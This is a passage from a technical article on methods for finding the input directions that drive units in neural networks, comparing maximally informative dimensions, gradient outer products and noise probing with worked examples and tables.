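where P is the original input distribution. Inputs that excite the unit strongly are more common under Q, and inputs that leave it off never occur. J is the KL divergence of Q from P, and J(v) is the same divergence after projecting both onto v. The data processing inequality states that processing two distributions in the same way can't increase the divergence between them, so J(v) ≤ J.

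Writing out the difference shows when the two are equal. Within a slice of inputs that have the same projection, a_v is constant, so averaging a log2(a_v) over the slice gives a_v log2(a_v). Therefore,

J − J(v) = E[(a/ā) log2(a/a_v)].

The right side is also a KL divergence, from Q to P(x) a_v(v·x)/ā, the distribution we would get if every input had the average activation of its slice. A KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical, which here requires a(x) = a_v(v·x) for every input, except possibly a set with zero probability. The score therefore reaches J only if the projection determines the activation. The same argument works for several directions.

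This test detects a direction that thresholding misses. For example, a unit's activation might be (1 + s2²) times s1 when s1 is positive and zero otherwise. Counting every positive activation as a spike hides s2. Treating the activation as a rate gives a total of 1.68 bits for Gaussian inputs, of which s1 captures 1.41. The description using s1 alone is therefore incomplete, and adding s2 recovers the missing 0.27 bits.

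Bayesian statisticians have studied the same quantity for a different purpose. A likelihood function is a known, non-negative function of many parameters, and approximating it with a function of a few projections saves computation. *Sharp detection of low-dimensional structure in probability measures* (2024) also finds that the best approximation is the average within each slice. *Certified dimension reduction in nonlinear Bayesian inverse problems* (2018) gives an upper limit on the loss that uses the gradient of the function's logarithm and requires the average squared length of this gradient, weighted by the function itself, to be finite. A rectified unit fails this condition because the gradient of ln a is w/a, which becomes so large near the threshold that the average is infinite.

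#### Activations below zero

Many activations can be negative but a rate can't, so it is cleanest to split the activation a into a positive part, max(0, a), and a negative part, max(0, −a), and analyse each as a separate unit. A set of directions determines a if and only if it determines both parts, so combining the directions from the two analyses gives the relevant subspace of a.

Adding a constant large enough to make every activation positive also preserves the subspace, but the scores then depend on the constant. As the constant grows, J(v) shrinks and becomes proportional to the variance of a_v, so the search approaches a least-squares fit. Taking absolute values is riskier because if s1 sets the size of an activation and s2 only its sign, the absolute value no longer depends on s2.

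### The scores for Gaussian inputs

We can calculate the scores exactly when the inputs are Gaussian. First, suppose we record only whether the unit is on, meaning that w·x is positive, and take "on" as the event. The unit is on for half of the inputs, so a/ā is 2 for those and 0 for the rest. The score along w is ½ × 2 × log2 2, or 1 bit.

For a guess v at an angle θ to w, inputs with projection s have values of w·x that scatter around s cos θ with a standard deviation of sin θ. The probability that the unit is on is therefore Φ(s/tan θ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is less than z. At 45 degrees this is Φ(s), which is equally likely to take any value u between 0 and 1. The score is then the average of 2u log2(2u) over that range, which equals

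1 − 1/(2 ln 2) ≈ 0.28 bits.

At 90 degrees, the unit is on half the time in every slice, and the score is 0. In this example, the "off" inputs mirror the "on" inputs, so counting only "on" events discards half of the mutual information in every direction and does not move the peak.

For the rectified unit with zero bias, the mean activation is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40, if w has length 1. The full score is

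J = ½ [log2(4π) − γ/ln 2] ≈ 1.41 bits,

where γ ≈ 0.577 is Euler's constant. Of these 1.41 bits, 1 bit comes from whether the unit is on and 0.41 from how strongly. A negative bias makes the unit more selective and raises the score. With b = −1, the unit is on for 16% of inputs and J is about 3.15 bits.

The table compares these scores with the share of the response's variance that each direction explains, which is what a least-squares fit maximizes.

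| Angle between v and w | On/off unit: bits | On/off unit: variance explained | Rectified unit: bits | Rectified unit: variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 100% | 1.41 | 100% |
| 10° | 0.82 | 84% | 1.33 | 96% |
| 45° | 0.28 | 33% | 0.60 | 43% |
| 90° | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |

An error of 10 degrees lowers the on/off unit's score by 18% but the rectified unit's by only about 5%. The on/off score has a sharp peak at the correct direction because even a slight tilt mixes "on" and "off" inputs near the threshold. For the rectified unit, the inputs mixed near the threshold have activations close to zero, so mixing them lowers the score much less.

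### Information or least squares

The two objectives rank these directions in the same order. Both belong to the family of Rényi divergences that Sharpee compared, whose members maximize

F = E[f_v^α] / (α − 1),

where f_v = a_v/ā for a network unit. Least squares corresponds to α = 2, and information to the limit as α approaches 1. The data processing inequality holds for the whole family. With enough data and the right number of directions, all of these objectives therefore lead to the same subspace.

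Sharpee's reason for preferring information was that it gives the smallest errors when spikes are plentiful but finite in number. This fits the Poisson equivalence, because maximum likelihood is the most accurate method for large samples when its noise model is correct. The proof starts from the formula

1 − overlap ≈ Tr′[B H⁻²] / (2 N_spike).

H describes how sharply the objective curves at its peak, and B describes how much its gradient at the correct direction varies between data sets. When the objective is information, B and H are equal, and Sharpee proved that no other member of the family gives a smaller error.

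This argument does not carry over to a noiseless unit. Sharpee derived B by assuming that spikes in different time bins are independent random events, and the noise in the simulations never fell below a quarter of the signal's standard deviation. Without noise, all inputs in a narrow slice along the correct direction have the same activation. The activation-weighted average input then equals the plain average in every slice, so the gradient is zero in every data set and B is zero. The formula therefore predicts zero error for every α and gives no reason to prefer information. Some error remains in practice because real slices have a finite width, but the proof doesn't establish which objective keeps that error smallest. Drawing artificial spikes from the activations would make the proof valid again by adding noise that the unit doesn't have.

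With no noise, other methods are also far more efficient than a histogram search. Each input that turns a rectified unit on gives an exact linear equation, a = w·x + b. A 900-pixel patch gives 901 unknowns, so 901 such inputs are normally enough to calculate w and b exactly. In Sharpee's simulation, MID's estimate was still about 11 degrees from a noisy cell's filter after about 50,000 spikes. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the equations work only if we already know that the unit is a rectifier applied directly to the pixels.

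The choice of objective still matters when the search allows fewer directions than the unit has. Consider again the unit that adds 1 when s1 is positive and 6 when s2 is in its top 1%. If s1 and s2 are independent, the scores for the two directions are as follows:

| Direction | Bits | Variance of a_v |
|---|---|---|
| s1 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| s2 | 0.27 | 0.36 |

Information ranks s1 first, and least squares ranks s2 first, because squaring gives more weight to rare, large activations. Neither ranking is wrong. Least squares is the natural choice for predicting the activation with the smallest squared error, and it accepts negative activations without adjustment. Information is less dominated by a few extreme activations, so it suits studying what usually drives the unit. If the two objectives disagree about the best direction even with ample data, the unit probably responds to more than one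 direction.

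## A second-layer unit whose weights and gradients are known

The weights of a second-layer unit are directions in the space of first-layer outputs, not in input space. But anyone who has the network also has the first layer's weights and can compute the unit's gradient at any input. Together, the first-layer weights and the gradients narrow down the relevant subspace before any search for informative projections begins.

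Call the outputs of the first-layer units h_j = max(0, w_j·x + b_j), with j running from 1 to M. The second-layer unit computes

a = max(0, c1h1 + c2h2 + ... + cMhM + d),

where the c_j are its weights and d is its bias.

### A limit from the first-layer weights

The input enters this formula only through the projections w_j·x. If we change the input at right angles to every w_j, no first-layer output changes, so a stays the same. The relevant subspace therefore lies inside the span of the w_j (the set of all their linear combinations). First-layer units with c_j = 0 can be left out, because they don't affect a. K is at most the number of first-layer units with nonzero c_j, and so never more than M. The limit of M also holds for units in later layers, as long as the input reaches them only through the first layer.

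This limit rules out a lot in a narrow network. In *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022) trained a network with 64 units per layer on face photographs of 27,648 numbers each. No unit in it can have more than 64 relevant directions, or 0.23% of the input dimensions. The limit usually rules out nothing once the width reaches the input dimension. In *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025) used 3,072 units per layer for small colour images of 3,072 numbers each. The weight vectors span the whole input space unless some of them are linear combinations of the others.

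The relevant subspace can also be smaller than the span. Suppose a unit reads four first-layer units and adds them up as

max(0, x1 + x2) − max(0, −x1 − x2) − max(0, x1) + max(0, −x1).

The first two terms equal x1 + x2, and the last two equal −x1, so the sum is x2. The unit therefore has one relevant direction, even though the weight vectors span a plane.

This kind of cancellation needs units that bend in the same place. A first-layer unit bends where w_j·x + b_j = 0, and the gradient of the weighted sum jumps by c_j w_j there if no other unit bends along the same boundary. The gradients on both sides lie in the sum's relevant subspace, so their difference, c_j w_j, does too, and so does w_j. *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* (Tansley, Massart and Cartis, 2025) uses such jumps to show that a particular function determines the first-layer weights of a small network,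 apart from their scale. The final rectifier can still remove relevant directions, and it removes all of them if the second-layer unit never turns on.

### Two small units and their gradients

The function that Tansley and colleagues studied is

a = max(0, x1) + max(0, x2).

The second-layer unit adds the outputs of two rectified first-layer units, whose weight vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The final rectifier makes no difference because the sum is never negative. The gradient is (1, 1) when both inputs are positive, (1, 0) or (0, 1) when only one is, and (0, 0) when neither is. If the four cases are equally common, the average gradient is (0.5, 0.5), which gives only one direction even though the unit's response depends on two.

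Adding a third first-layer unit gives a harder case:

a = max(0, x1) + max(0, x2) − max(0, x1 + x2).

This unit is off when x1 and x2 have the same sign. When they have opposite signs, its activation is the smaller of their absolute values. For standard Gaussian inputs, its gradient is zero half the time and (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1) an eighth of the time each. These gradients average to zero, so the spike-triggered average, which is proportional to the average gradient under Gaussian white noise, would miss both directions.

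The gradient outer product avoids the cancellation by multiplying each gradient by its own transpose before averaging:

G = E[∇a ∇aᵀ].

A gradient and its negative contribute the same matrix, so they add up. For the three-unit example, G is a quarter of the identity matrix, and its two equal eigenvalues show that both directions matter equally. For the two-unit example, Tansley and colleagues calculated

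G = ¼ (2 1; 1 2),

where the semicolon separates the rows. Its eigenvalues are 0.75 along the diagonal (1, 1)/√2 and 0.25 along (1, −1)/√2. Neither eigenvector is one of the first-layer weight vectors. As with MID, the method finds the plane but not the particular axes that the network uses to build its response.

### Why the gradients span the relevant subspace

For any direction z, the number z·∇a is the slope of the activation along z, and

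zᵀGz = E[(z·∇a)²]

is the average of the squared slope. If z is at right angles to the relevant subspace, moving along z never changes the activation. The slope is then zero everywhere, and G has an eigenvalue of zero for z.

The converse holds if the input distribution has full support. A network built from rectifiers divides the input space into regions and is linear within each one, and full support gives every region some probability. If the average squared slope along z is zero, the slope along z must be zero in every region, because a nonzero slope in any of them would make the average positive. The activation is also continuous, so it is constant along z, and z is at right angles to the relevant subspace. The eigenvectors of G with nonzero eigenvalues therefore span exactly the relevant subspace.

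The gradients have to come from the unit's continuous activation, before any threshold turns it into an event. An on/off version of the unit is constant within each region and changes only by jumping at the boundaries, so its G is zero, although MID can still find its directions.

Bruna and Hsu (2025) give the general argument in *Survey on algorithms for multi-index models* and credit it to Samarov. In a multi-index model, the average response depends on the input only through a few projections. They note that the gradient approach, unlike the simpler methods based on averages, needs no Gaussian assumption. Its main drawback is that gradients are hard to estimate efficiently in high dimensions, which is a serious problem for a recorded neuron but not for a network unit whose gradients are known.

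Each exact gradient lies in the relevant subspace, so finding all the directions for a unit with 30 relevant directions takes at least 30 gradients, and often not many more. Apart from rounding, the eigenvalues of G for directions outside the subspace are zero even in a small sample. But a finite sample can miss directions that matter only for rare inputs. If a unit is off for every sampled input, all its gradients are zero, so G contains no information about what would turn it on.

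### From engineering to trained networks

Engineers use the same matrix to simplify computationally demanding simulations. According to *Discovering an active subspace in a single-diode solar cell model* (2014), Samarov called it an average derivative functional, and the term "active subspace methods" first appeared in a 2010 doctoral thesis by Russi. Paul Constantine, who wrote the ridge recovery study with Glaws and Cook, published a book on active subspaces in 2015. Active subspaces have a similar appeal to MID. *Computing active subspaces with Monte Carlo* (2014) notes that the computation required for some simulation studies grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so reducing that number can make an infeasible study possible.

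An active subspace is spanned by only the leading eigenvectors of G, so it may leave out relevant directions with small eigenvalues. A practical rule in *Global sensitivity metrics from active subspaces* (2015) is to keep the eigenvectors before the largest gap between eigenvalues, because a large gap makes it possible to estimate the subspace accurately from randomly sampled gradients. One can then approximate the function by its average over the dropped directions. The dropped eigenvalues bound the mean squared error of this approximation, and for standard Gaussian inputs the error is at most their sum.

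In a 2024 *Science* paper, Radhakrishnan and colleagues applied the matrix to trained networks. They compared G for a network's output with W1ᵀW1, the sum of w_j w_jᵀ over all first-layer units. They proposed that training makes the two matrices proportional, and that the same holds in later layers with gradients taken with respect to each layer's own input. This proposal is called the neural feature ansatz, and later versions allow a power of G. In four tasks with face photographs, such as detecting a smile or a necktie, the correlation between the two first-layer matrices was between 0.970 and 0.998. Across 121 tasks with tabular data, the median correlation was above 0.85.

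Radhakrishnan and colleagues also used G to examine a network that they trained to detect lipstick with 90.79% accuracy. The diagonal of G, which lists the average squared slope for each pixel, was unexpectedly large around the eyes. When they replaced the lips in every test photograph with those of one person, accuracy dropped by only 3.66%. Replacing the eye region highlighted in G reduced it by 27.22%. The replacement test is better evidence than the picture of G alone because it measures how accuracy responds to large changes in the pixels.

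The ansatz does not always hold. In the two-unit example, W1ᵀW1 is the identity matrix, while G has unequal eigenvalues, so no power of G is proportional to W1ᵀW1. Tansley and colleagues used this as a counterexample. They also proved that, for networks without rectifiers, the ansatz holds under idealized training with the L-th root of G, where L is the number of layers.

Boix-Adsera and colleagues built a case in which G and W1ᵀW1 have almost nothing in common. Their network learned the function 0.02·x1x2 + x3x4, and nearly all of its training inputs were (1, 1, 0, 0). The gradient at that input is (0.02, 0.02, 0, 0), so G consists almost entirely of the first two directions. About one input in 100,000 came from a wider set on which x3x4 matters much more. Because of these rare inputs and a training penalty on large weights, the network put most of its weight on x3 and x4. The cosine similarity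 between G and W1ᵀW1 was below 0.068, where 1 would mean that the two were proportional.

The same matrix can guide learning when the true function is unknown. A recursive feature machine repeatedly fits a simpler model, computes its G, and uses it to reweight the inputs for the next fit. Zhu, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace*, proved that a fitted model can reveal the relevant subspace before it predicts well. Suppose the target is a polynomial of degree 4 in 100 inputs, and its terms up to degree 2 already involve every relevant direction. Their method needs on the order of 100⁴, or 100 million, samples to predict accurately, but somewhere between 10,000 and a million to find the subspace. But *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (2026) proves that in another setting, the share of G that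 falls inside the target's subspace shrinks towards zero, even when G is averaged over unlimited fresh inputs.

Neither result limits the analysis of a network unit, since its gradients are those of the function we want to understand. Both results matter for the digital twins that Wingert and colleagues fitted to neurons. A twin's gradients may give the right subspace even when its predictions are mediocre, but they can also give the wrong one.

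### Statistical relatives of MID

Statisticians developed several of the neuroscientists' tools independently. The spike-triggered average corresponds to the simplest estimator in Bruna and Hsu's survey, which averages the inputs after multiplying each by its response. Spike-triggered covariance is a close relative of principal Hessian directions, the leading eigenvectors of

E[y(xxᵀ − I)],

where y is the response and I is the identity matrix. For standard Gaussian inputs, this equals the average matrix of second derivatives. Each method has its own blind spot. With the response z², where z is the projection onto the one relevant direction, the first method gives zero. With z³ − 3z, both do, because the first and second derivatives average to zero. The average squared slope is 18, so the gradient outer product finds the direction in both cases.

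Sliced inverse regression, which Li introduced in 1991, sorts the inputs by their response, divides them into slices, averages the inputs in each slice, and looks for the directions along which these averages vary most. MID also uses slices, but it sorts inputs by their projection onto a guessed direction and has to repeat the process for every guess. Sliced inverse regression needs only one pass and no starting guess. It finds the direction for z³ − 3z, since every response above 2 comes from a z above 2. It fails for z² because positive and negative values of z cancel in each slice. It also relies on restrictive assumptions about the inputs that photographs are unlikely to satisfy.

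Looking at the inputs that produce a given response can greatly reduce the number of samples needed. For a noiseless polynomial of degree s in a few directions, Bruna and Hsu describe an algorithm by Chen and Meka whose sample size grows almost in proportion to the input dimension D. Methods that only average inputs weighted by the raw response can need about D^(s/2) samples. The algorithm's guarantee doesn't apply directly to a rectified unit, because a rectified unit isn't a polynomial.

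The method most similar to MID is the max-sliced mutual information of Tsur and colleagues, which projects the output as well as the input. When the input and output are jointly Gaussian, it gives the same projections as canonical correlation analysis, which maximizes correlation. Tsur and colleagues train a small network to estimate the information, instead of using histograms, and adjust the projections at the same time. This could help MID find several directions, although the infinite information of a noiseless activation would remain a problem.

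*Curse of Slicing* (2025) criticizes the measure for capturing only some of the dependence, so that it can fall while the full mutual information rises. For example, suppose a layer has two outputs, each correlated with a different input, and all the variables are Gaussian. With correlations of 0.9 and 0, the total information is 1.20 bits, and the best pair of projections captures all of it. With correlations of 0.8 and 0.8, the total rises to 1.47 bits, but the best pair captures only 0.74 bits. A low score for the best single direction may therefore mean that the dependence is spread across several directions rather than weak.

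### Steep directions that hardly matter

Gradients and information can rank the same directions in opposite orders. Consider an activation

a = x1 + 0.1 sin(30·x2)

with standard Gaussian inputs. The slope along x1 is always 1. Along x2 it is 3 cos(30·x2), whose square averages 4.5. The gradient outer product therefore puts x2 well ahead. But the sine term never exceeds 0.1 in size and has a variance of only 0.005, so x2 explains about 0.5% of the activation's variance and x1 explains the rest.

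An information score is consistent with the variance. If we count the unit as "on" when a is positive, that event carries 1 bit, of which the projection onto x1 captures about 0.93 bits and the projection onto x2 about 0.002. A one-dimensional active subspace would keep x2 and discard nearly everything that determines the activation.

The error limit for active subspaces still holds here, but the actual error can be far below it. Dropping x1 gives an error of 1, equal to the limit, while dropping x2 gives an error of 0.005, against a limit of 4.5. With standard Gaussian inputs, a small eigenvalue proves that a direction is unimportant, but a large one proves only that the activation is steep along it. Tansley and colleagues give an extreme example, the family of functions cos(n²x1)/n + x2. As n grows, the function approaches x2, while the average squared slope along x1 grows without bound.

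Moving x2 from 0 to 0.05 changes the activation by about 0.1, twice as much as the same step in x1. This makes x2 the better place to start when looking for tiny input changes that alter the unit's response. Larger steps along x2 change the activation little more, because the sine reverses direction.

The opposite error occurs when a unit is flat wherever the data are. Take

a = max(0, x1 + 1) − max(0, x1 − 1),

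which is 0 below x1 = −1, rises steadily, and stays at 2 above x1 = 1. Suppose x1 is always either −3 or 3, equally often. Every gradient is zero, so G finds no relevant direction at all. Yet x1 completely determines whether the activation is 0 or 2, and MID gives it the full score of 1 bit. Gradients measure the effect of small changes, and here only a large one matters.

### When the best direction is one the unit never reads

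MID may return a direction outside the relevant subspace if it searches for fewer directions than the unit responds to. The same error can occur with recorded cells, and Sharpee and colleagues analysed it in an appendix.

In the three-unit example, the second-layer unit is on exactly when x1 and x2 have opposite signs. We can add a third pixel, x3, that has zero weight in every first-layer unit. In the data, x3 is 1 when x1 and x2 have opposite signs and −1 otherwise, except in a random 5% of inputs, where its sign is flipped. If x1 and x2 are drawn from independent standard Gaussians, the best single direction in the relevant plane is a diagonal, which captures 0.28 of the 1 bit. The projection onto x3 captures 0.71 bits. A search for one direction will therefore move out of the plane towards x3, even though x3 has no effect on the unit.

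Sharpee and colleagues attribute such errors to correlations among the inputs, but in this example x3 has zero correlation with x1 and with x2. It depends on the two jointly, in a nonlinear way. Their analysis explains why this matters. Let v1 be the best direction within a two-dimensional relevant subspace, and let f1 be the nonlinearity measured along v1 alone. The gradient of the score at v1 is

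∇I(v1) = (1/ln 2) ∫∫ ds1 ds2 P(s1, s2) ⟨x | s1, s2⟩ [f(s1, s2) − f1(s1)] (d/ds1) ln f1(s1).

The term ⟨x | s1, s2⟩ is the average of all inputs whose projections are s1 and s2. Because v1 is the best direction in the plane, the integral is zero for any pixel whose average is a linear function of s1 and s2. The integral can be nonzero, and move the search out of the plane, only for a pixel whose average is a nonlinear function of s1 and s2.

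This risk doesn't arise with Gaussian inputs, because a projection onto a direction outside the plane is then at best a noisy copy of some projection within it, and noise can't add information.

Allowing two directions solves the problem in the example because the relevant plane captures the full bit. If x3 always matched, however, x3 alone would also capture the full bit. Comparing this with the total information would then wrongly suggest that the search had finished, and more data of the same kind could not distinguish the two descriptions. Bruna and Hsu therefore require conditions on the inputs before referring to a single correct subspace. For example, it is enough that the possible inputs fill an open, convex region, with no gaps or missing dimensions.

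The weights and gradients avoid this confusion. Every w_j has a zero in the third position, so every gradient does too. Changing x3 while holding the other two pixels fixed would therefore not change the unit's response, however well x3 predicts it.

### Directions the data leave undetermined

Data can also be too narrow to determine a direction completely. Suppose a first-layer unit has weights (0.6, 0.8), but the second pixel is black (0) in every image. The projection onto the true direction is then 0.6 times the first pixel. Any direction that gives the first pixel a nonzero weight, such as (1, 0), produces the same projections apart from their scale, so it has the same score.

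Sharpee and colleagues derived the gradient of the score from the fact that the score depends on v only through the distributions of the projections. If z is at right angles to every input, adding z to v leaves all the projections unchanged, so the score can't be used to determine how much of z belongs in the answer. The search also adds none of z, because it starts from one of the inputs and moves along differences between averages of inputs, which keeps it within their span. In the example, it returns (1, 0), which is 53 degrees from the true direction, and scores it as capturing all the information.

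This is a practical problem whenever there are fewer images than pixels. In one experiment, Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained a network on 1,000 colour pictures of planes and trucks, each 96 by 96 pixels. These pictures span at most 1,000 of the 27,648 input dimensions. If they are linearly independent, any list of 1,000 projections can be produced by some direction. Some direction will therefore separate the pictures that turn a unit on from those that don't, so a perfect score is no evidence that the direction is right.

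A single gradient, taken at an input that turns the first-layer unit on, gives the exact answer, (0.6, 0.8). It includes the slope along the second pixel even though that pixel is the same in every image. But if a second-layer unit depends on that pixel only through max(0, x2 − 1), the slope along it is zero at every image, because x2 = 0 in all of them. The first-layer weights still show that the unit might depend on the pixel, but finding out whether it does requires trying inputs with x2 above 1.

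### Sensitivity and what drives the unit

To find out what the unit could respond to, including inputs missing from the data set, one should start with the weights and take gradients at a wide range of inputs, such as photographs, noise and mixtures of the two. The eigenvalues of G then describe how sensitive the unit is to small changes around those inputs. Finding out what drives the unit on photographs requires scoring projections of photographs, using MID, the activation-weighted score J(v) or a least-squares fit.

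One can combine the two steps by using the gradients to find the relevant subspace and then searching only within it for the most informative directions. For a unit with three relevant directions and 900 pixels, each candidate direction then has three adjustable weights instead of 900. The search can't give weight to a pixel like x3, which lies outside the subspace, and it would still rank x1 above x2 in the sine example. If the data don't vary along some direction in the subspace, the score still can't determine that direction's weight, but the gradients have already shown that the unit is sensitive to it.

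This shortcut helps only if the subspace is small. In a wide network, many eigenvalues of G may be small without being zero, so the range of G can fill the whole input space. Some directions must then be dropped, and the sine example shows that choosing them by eigenvalue alone is risky. A safer check is to replace each photograph's component along the dropped directions with that of another photograph, and measure how much the activation changes. Unlike a gradient, this tests changes as large as those in the data. But the resulting mixtures may not look like photographs, so a large change could reflect the unit's response to unnatural inputs.

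## Units in image classifiers probed with noise and with photographs

Noise is a natural first choice for probing a trained network because it satisfies the conditions of the older methods and the network can process many images quickly. Borji and Lin (2019), in *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, ran a million small noise images through a 152-layer image classifier in just over two minutes. Showing an animal a million images at 30 a second would take more than nine hours. Noise works well for units near the input but poorly for units in deeper layers.

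### Digit templates from a million noise images

Borji and Lin's main experiments used a small convolutional network, in which each first-layer unit applies a grid of weights, called a kernel, to a small patch of the image. They trained it on MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits, until it classified 99.2% of test digits correctly. Then they gave it a million white-noise images. The network assigns every input to a digit, so they grouped the noise images by assigned digit and averaged each group. Each average is a spike-triggered average (STA) in which the "spike" is the network's assignment of an image to that digit.

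The averages for 0 to 7 were easy to recognize as digits. The network classified most of the noise images as 8, but it classified the average for 8 as a 2. It classified the other nine averages correctly.

A template's resemblance to a digit was a poor guide to how much it captures. Borji and Lin assigned each test digit to the template with which it had the largest dot product. Accuracy was 25.8% with the network's templates, against 10% for guessing. It was 47.6% with templates from logistic regression, a classifier with a single layer of weights, even though those templates did not look like digits. One likely reason is that a single-layer classifier compares one projection per class, while a convolutional network depends on many directions that one average cannot represent.

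The method did worse on CIFAR-10, which contains colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as frogs and planes. The templates did not resemble the classes, although they classified 23.7% of test images correctly. Borji and Lin suggest that the objects in CIFAR-10 are less consistently aligned than the digits in MNIST. A frog can face either way and sit anywhere in the frame, so no single template matches every photograph of a frog.

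Noise can also expose behaviour that tests with ordinary images would miss. In another experiment, half the zeros in the training set had a small cross in the top-left corner and were labelled as 1. The trained network classified clean digits almost perfectly but classified marked zeros as 1. The noise templates showed a strong response at the cross's location. A search that used only clean digits could not have found this response, because nothing in them resembles the cross.

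### Single units and dead filters

Borji and Lin also computed STAs for individual units and reported that the filters were exactly the same as the trained kernels. Theory predicts this match in the first layer for Gaussian white noise. It confirms that the method works, but Borji and Lin already had the kernels. The STA gives only one direction for a deeper unit.

Some rectified units in the CIFAR-10 network were dead, meaning they gave no usable response, so Borji and Lin replaced the rectifiers in its convolutional layers with tanh functions. This made the filters visible but changed the network being studied. Recording the total that a unit computes just before its rectifier is less invasive. This total usually varies even when the unit is off, unless the layers before it are off too.

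Spike-triggered covariance (STC) can find several directions per unit. Richert, Fisher and colleagues (2016), in *Fundamental principles of cortical computation*, applied it to a network that models the visual cortex. The network was trained without labels to predict what would come next in three nature documentaries, not to classify images. Its first level contains a layer of "complex cells", which they probed with 500,000 random colour frames of 10 by 10 pixels, or 300 input values each.

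They showed results for four cells. Each had several suppressive directions and several excitatory ones, whose stripes had similar orientations but different positions and widths. These cells resemble the simulated complex cell on which Sharpee and colleagues tested MID, although that cell had only two directions. The STC theorem holds only approximately here if the random colour values were uniform instead of Gaussian.

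For each unit at the top of the network, Richert and colleagues picked the nine film frames for which the unit was most selective, instead of using noise. They also searched for an ideal image among combinations of 1,000 patterns common in the films.

### Why noise seldom reaches deep units

White noise spreads its variation evenly over all input directions, while photographs concentrate theirs in a few coarse patterns. Suppose each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image has a standard deviation of 1, and every pair has a correlation of 0.3. Along the direction that measures overall brightness, the standard deviation is √(1 + 3,071 × 0.3), or about 30. For white noise of the same contrast, it is 1. If projections onto this direction followed a bell curve, a unit that turns on when the projection exceeds 30 would respond to about 16% of the photographs. A noise image would have to be 30 standard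 deviations above average to turn it on, and the probability of that is about 1 in 10^197.

A compromise is to give the noise some of the structure of photographs. Borji and Lin made random mixtures of small striped patterns, modelled on the training images. This raised the accuracy of the MNIST templates from 25.8% to 35.5%, but slightly lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10, from 23.7% to 21.7%. If the random numbers used to make such images are Gaussian, the images are too, and the STA still works after correction for their covariance. But the MNIST mixtures had only 250 adjustable components, so they gave no information about directions outside that 250-dimensional space.

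Structured noise did not drive larger networks reliably either. Borji and Lin gave a million such images to classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The 152-layer network assigned no images to 564 of the classes, and two others put every image into a single class. The test was harsh because these networks were trained on 224-by-224-pixel images and the noise was only 32 by 32.

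Photographs activate deep units because the network was trained on them. But photographs don't follow a Gaussian distribution, so the researcher needs a method that doesn't require Gaussian inputs, such as maximally informative dimensions (MID). MID relies on histograms, and a deep unit may have too many relevant directions for them to be estimated well.

### Replacing the histogram with a critic

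In *Scalable maximally informative dimensions analysis of deep neural networks*, a talk scheduled for the American Physical Society's March meeting, Kim and Schwab (2020) proposed a way to avoid the histograms. They maximize a variational lower bound, which cannot exceed the information but can approach it as a flexible function called a critic improves. The critic is usually a small neural network.

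For MID, the critic takes the K projections s = (s1, ..., sK) of an input and returns one number, T(s). Let an event be an activation above some threshold. One suitable bound, named after Donsker and Varadhan, is

L = E_event[T(s)] − ln E_all[exp(T(s))].

The first average covers the inputs that caused an event, and the second covers all inputs. L increases when the critic outputs high numbers for projections that are common before events and low numbers for the rest. Dividing L by ln 2 converts it to bits.

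To see why L cannot exceed the information, treat the critic as a guess about which projections precede events:

Q(s) = P(s) exp(T(s)) / Z, where Z = E_all[exp(T(s))].

Substituting this into L gives

L = D(P(s | event) || P(s)) − D(P(s | event) || Q(s)),

with both divergences in natural units. The first is MID's usual score for these directions. The second is never negative, and it is zero when the guess is correct. At that point exp(T)/Z equals the nonlinearity f, so training the critic also recovers f.

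In the earlier example, half of the inputs have a high projection but 90% of events follow one, so the true score is 0.53 bits. A critic that returns 0 for every input gives L = 0. A critic that returns 1 for high projections and 0 for low ones gives L = 0.40 bits. Raising the 1 to ln 9, about 2.2, gives the full 0.53 bits, because events are nine times as likely after a high projection as after a low one. Raising it to 5 overstates this ratio, and L falls to 0.27 bits.

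The search then works as follows:

1. Start with K random directions and an untrained critic.
2. Run a batch of images through the network and note which ones cause an event.
3. Project the images onto the directions and calculate L.
4. Use the gradient of L to adjust the directions and the critic together.
5. Repeat with new batches, then measure L on images that the search has not used.

A histogram over 20 directions with ten bins per axis would have 10^20 bins, while a critic with two hidden layers of 100 units has about 12,000 weights.

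#### What a bound can get wrong

Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019) compared several such bounds in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* and found that they all get worse when the information is large. The Donsker–Varadhan formula is a true bound only if the average inside the logarithm is exact. With a finite batch, the logarithm of the estimated average tends to be too low, so L tends to be too high. Replacing ln Z with Z/e, which is never smaller, removes this bias but makes the estimate very noisy.

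InfoNCE, a steadier alternative, gives the critic a batch of inputs and activations and scores how well it matches them up. The estimate can't exceed the logarithm of the batch size, so a batch of 1,024 limits it to 10 bits. Poole and colleagues also constructed intermediate bounds that are less steady but have a higher limit. The limit matters for a continuous, noiseless activation, which can have infinite mutual information with the input, but not for a thresholded unit, whose yes-or-no output can have at most 1 bit.

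A low value could be due to either the directions or the critic. The review *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* similarly calls variational estimates of information in trained networks hard to interpret because they depend on the model used to make them. With MID, however, if L on a large set of unused images comes close to the total of −log2 P(event), the directions are sufficient for those images. If L falls short, a better critic might close the gap without any new directions.

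#### What Kim and Schwab reported

According to their abstract, Kim and Schwab used their method on a deep network trained on CIFAR-10, and it can efficiently extract a large number of informative dimensions. The abstract contains no numbers and does not specify which bound they used, which units they studied or how many directions they found. No full paper, thesis or code for the method appears to be public, although Sharpee Lab's *Code* page still offers the original MID program. The idea is mathematically sound, but the abstract is not enough to judge how well the method works on a real network.

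### Fifty thousand photographs or a million activations

A critic makes the nonlinearity easier to estimate, but finding the directions still requires data. The rule of thumb from the simulated visual neuron is that the error, 1 − overlap, is about D/(2 N_spike). CIFAR-10 has D = 3,072 and 50,000 training images. In that simulation, the error for photographs was about nine times what the rule predicted, so the last column of the table multiplies the predicted error by nine.

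| Data for one direction | Events | Error by the rule | Nine times the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training images, 5% of which turn the unit on | 2,500 | 0.61 | no usable estimate |
| Training images, if all of them turned the unit on | 50,000 | 0.031 (14°) | 0.28 (44°) |
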